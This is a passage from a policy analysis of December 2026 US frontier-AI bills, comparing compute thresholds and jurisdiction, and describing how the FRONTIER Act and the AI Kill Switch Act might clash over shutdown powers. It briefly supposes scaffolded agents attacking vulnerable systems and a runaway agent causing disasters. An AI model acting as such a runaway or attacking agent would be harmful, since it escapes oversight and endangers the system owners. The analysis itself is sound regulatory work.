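Such a rule would still miss an ingenious scaffold that stayed within the limits. Catching one would require regular reassessment using the best public scaffolds at the time.

In Case B, the developer hasn't changed its own deployment, so the outside firm's launch wouldn't require a report under the FRONTIER Act. An independent assessor could still ask what customers' agents can do with the model and whether the developer is watching for surprises. In Case C, the model is below the threshold, so none of this applies. Even under a law that covered the developer, a later assessment couldn't bring back the published weights, but it could warn the owners of vulnerable systems that a cheap agent can now attack them. That warning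 would help if they have time to make repairs.

### Who can change the threshold later

The five designs above would take time to pass and test. A simpler response to better scaffolds would be for a legislature to lower the compute threshold, since scaffolds might let smaller models pose the same danger. The existing proposals differ greatly in who could lower it.

| Law or bill | Compute trigger | Power to change it |
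|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | A state agency, by yearly regulation |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| 2025 federal bill on advanced AI | 10^26 operations | Energy Secretary proposes; Congress must approve |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Under Secretary, but only upwards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth $100 million | Homeland Security, by yearly rule |
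| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations | A new department's secretary, yearly |

The first row reflects a late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. The account of the 2025 bill comes from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the training-compute threshold but not lower it, which is hard to defend. The Act requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms let a model do more with less training compute, which would often be a reason to lower the threshold. If scaffolds made models like the one in Case C dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

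### The argument for keeping the model trigger

Many legislators see the high threshold as an advantage because it exempts small firms. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill for focusing on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, said it concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models.

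The cost of training supports them. At the prices used above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a start-up is unlikely to become a frontier developer by accident. At the European figure of 10^25, the cost falls to about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A threshold that applied to scaffolds would cost almost nothing to cross and could cover thousands of businesses, many of which would pay for legal advice before safety testing.

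This protection weakens as chips become cheaper, because the same number of operations costs less each year. A spending or revenue floor protects small firms more directly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the House sponsors' June draft, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. The July bill uses revenue only for the higher tiers.

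The argument is strong against extending the trigger to everyone who writes a scaffold, but much weaker against adding duties for developers who are already covered. Requiring the company in Case A to assess its agent before launch would not bring any small firms under the law, and neither would requiring it to watch for dangerous agents like the one in Case B. The hard choice is in Case C, where wider coverage would mean either lowering the threshold for developers or placing duties on individual users.

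### The federal bills in December 2026

Sponsors introduced the two main House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

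The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act could conflict. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and that no other federal body may restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The AI Kill Switch Act gives Homeland Security a shutdown power once an incident has occurred. If a runaway agent had already caused one disaster and threatened another, both departments might claim authority, or a company might dispute whether Homeland Security had any.

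As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, but it would preserve state rules on deployers and users. California might therefore be unable to make a developer retest its model for new scaffolds, but still able to regulate the outside firm that sells an agent in Case B. That would encourage states to regulate the many firms that the model trigger was meant to exclude.

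On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill that would keep stronger state laws and displace weaker ones, but the text was still unpublished a week later. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

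Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends on 3 January. Bills that don't pass by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority, where Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking post. Rep. Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, also supports a kill switch and said in October that bipartisan AI legislation might pass after the election. Lieu doubted that a comprehensive package could pass.
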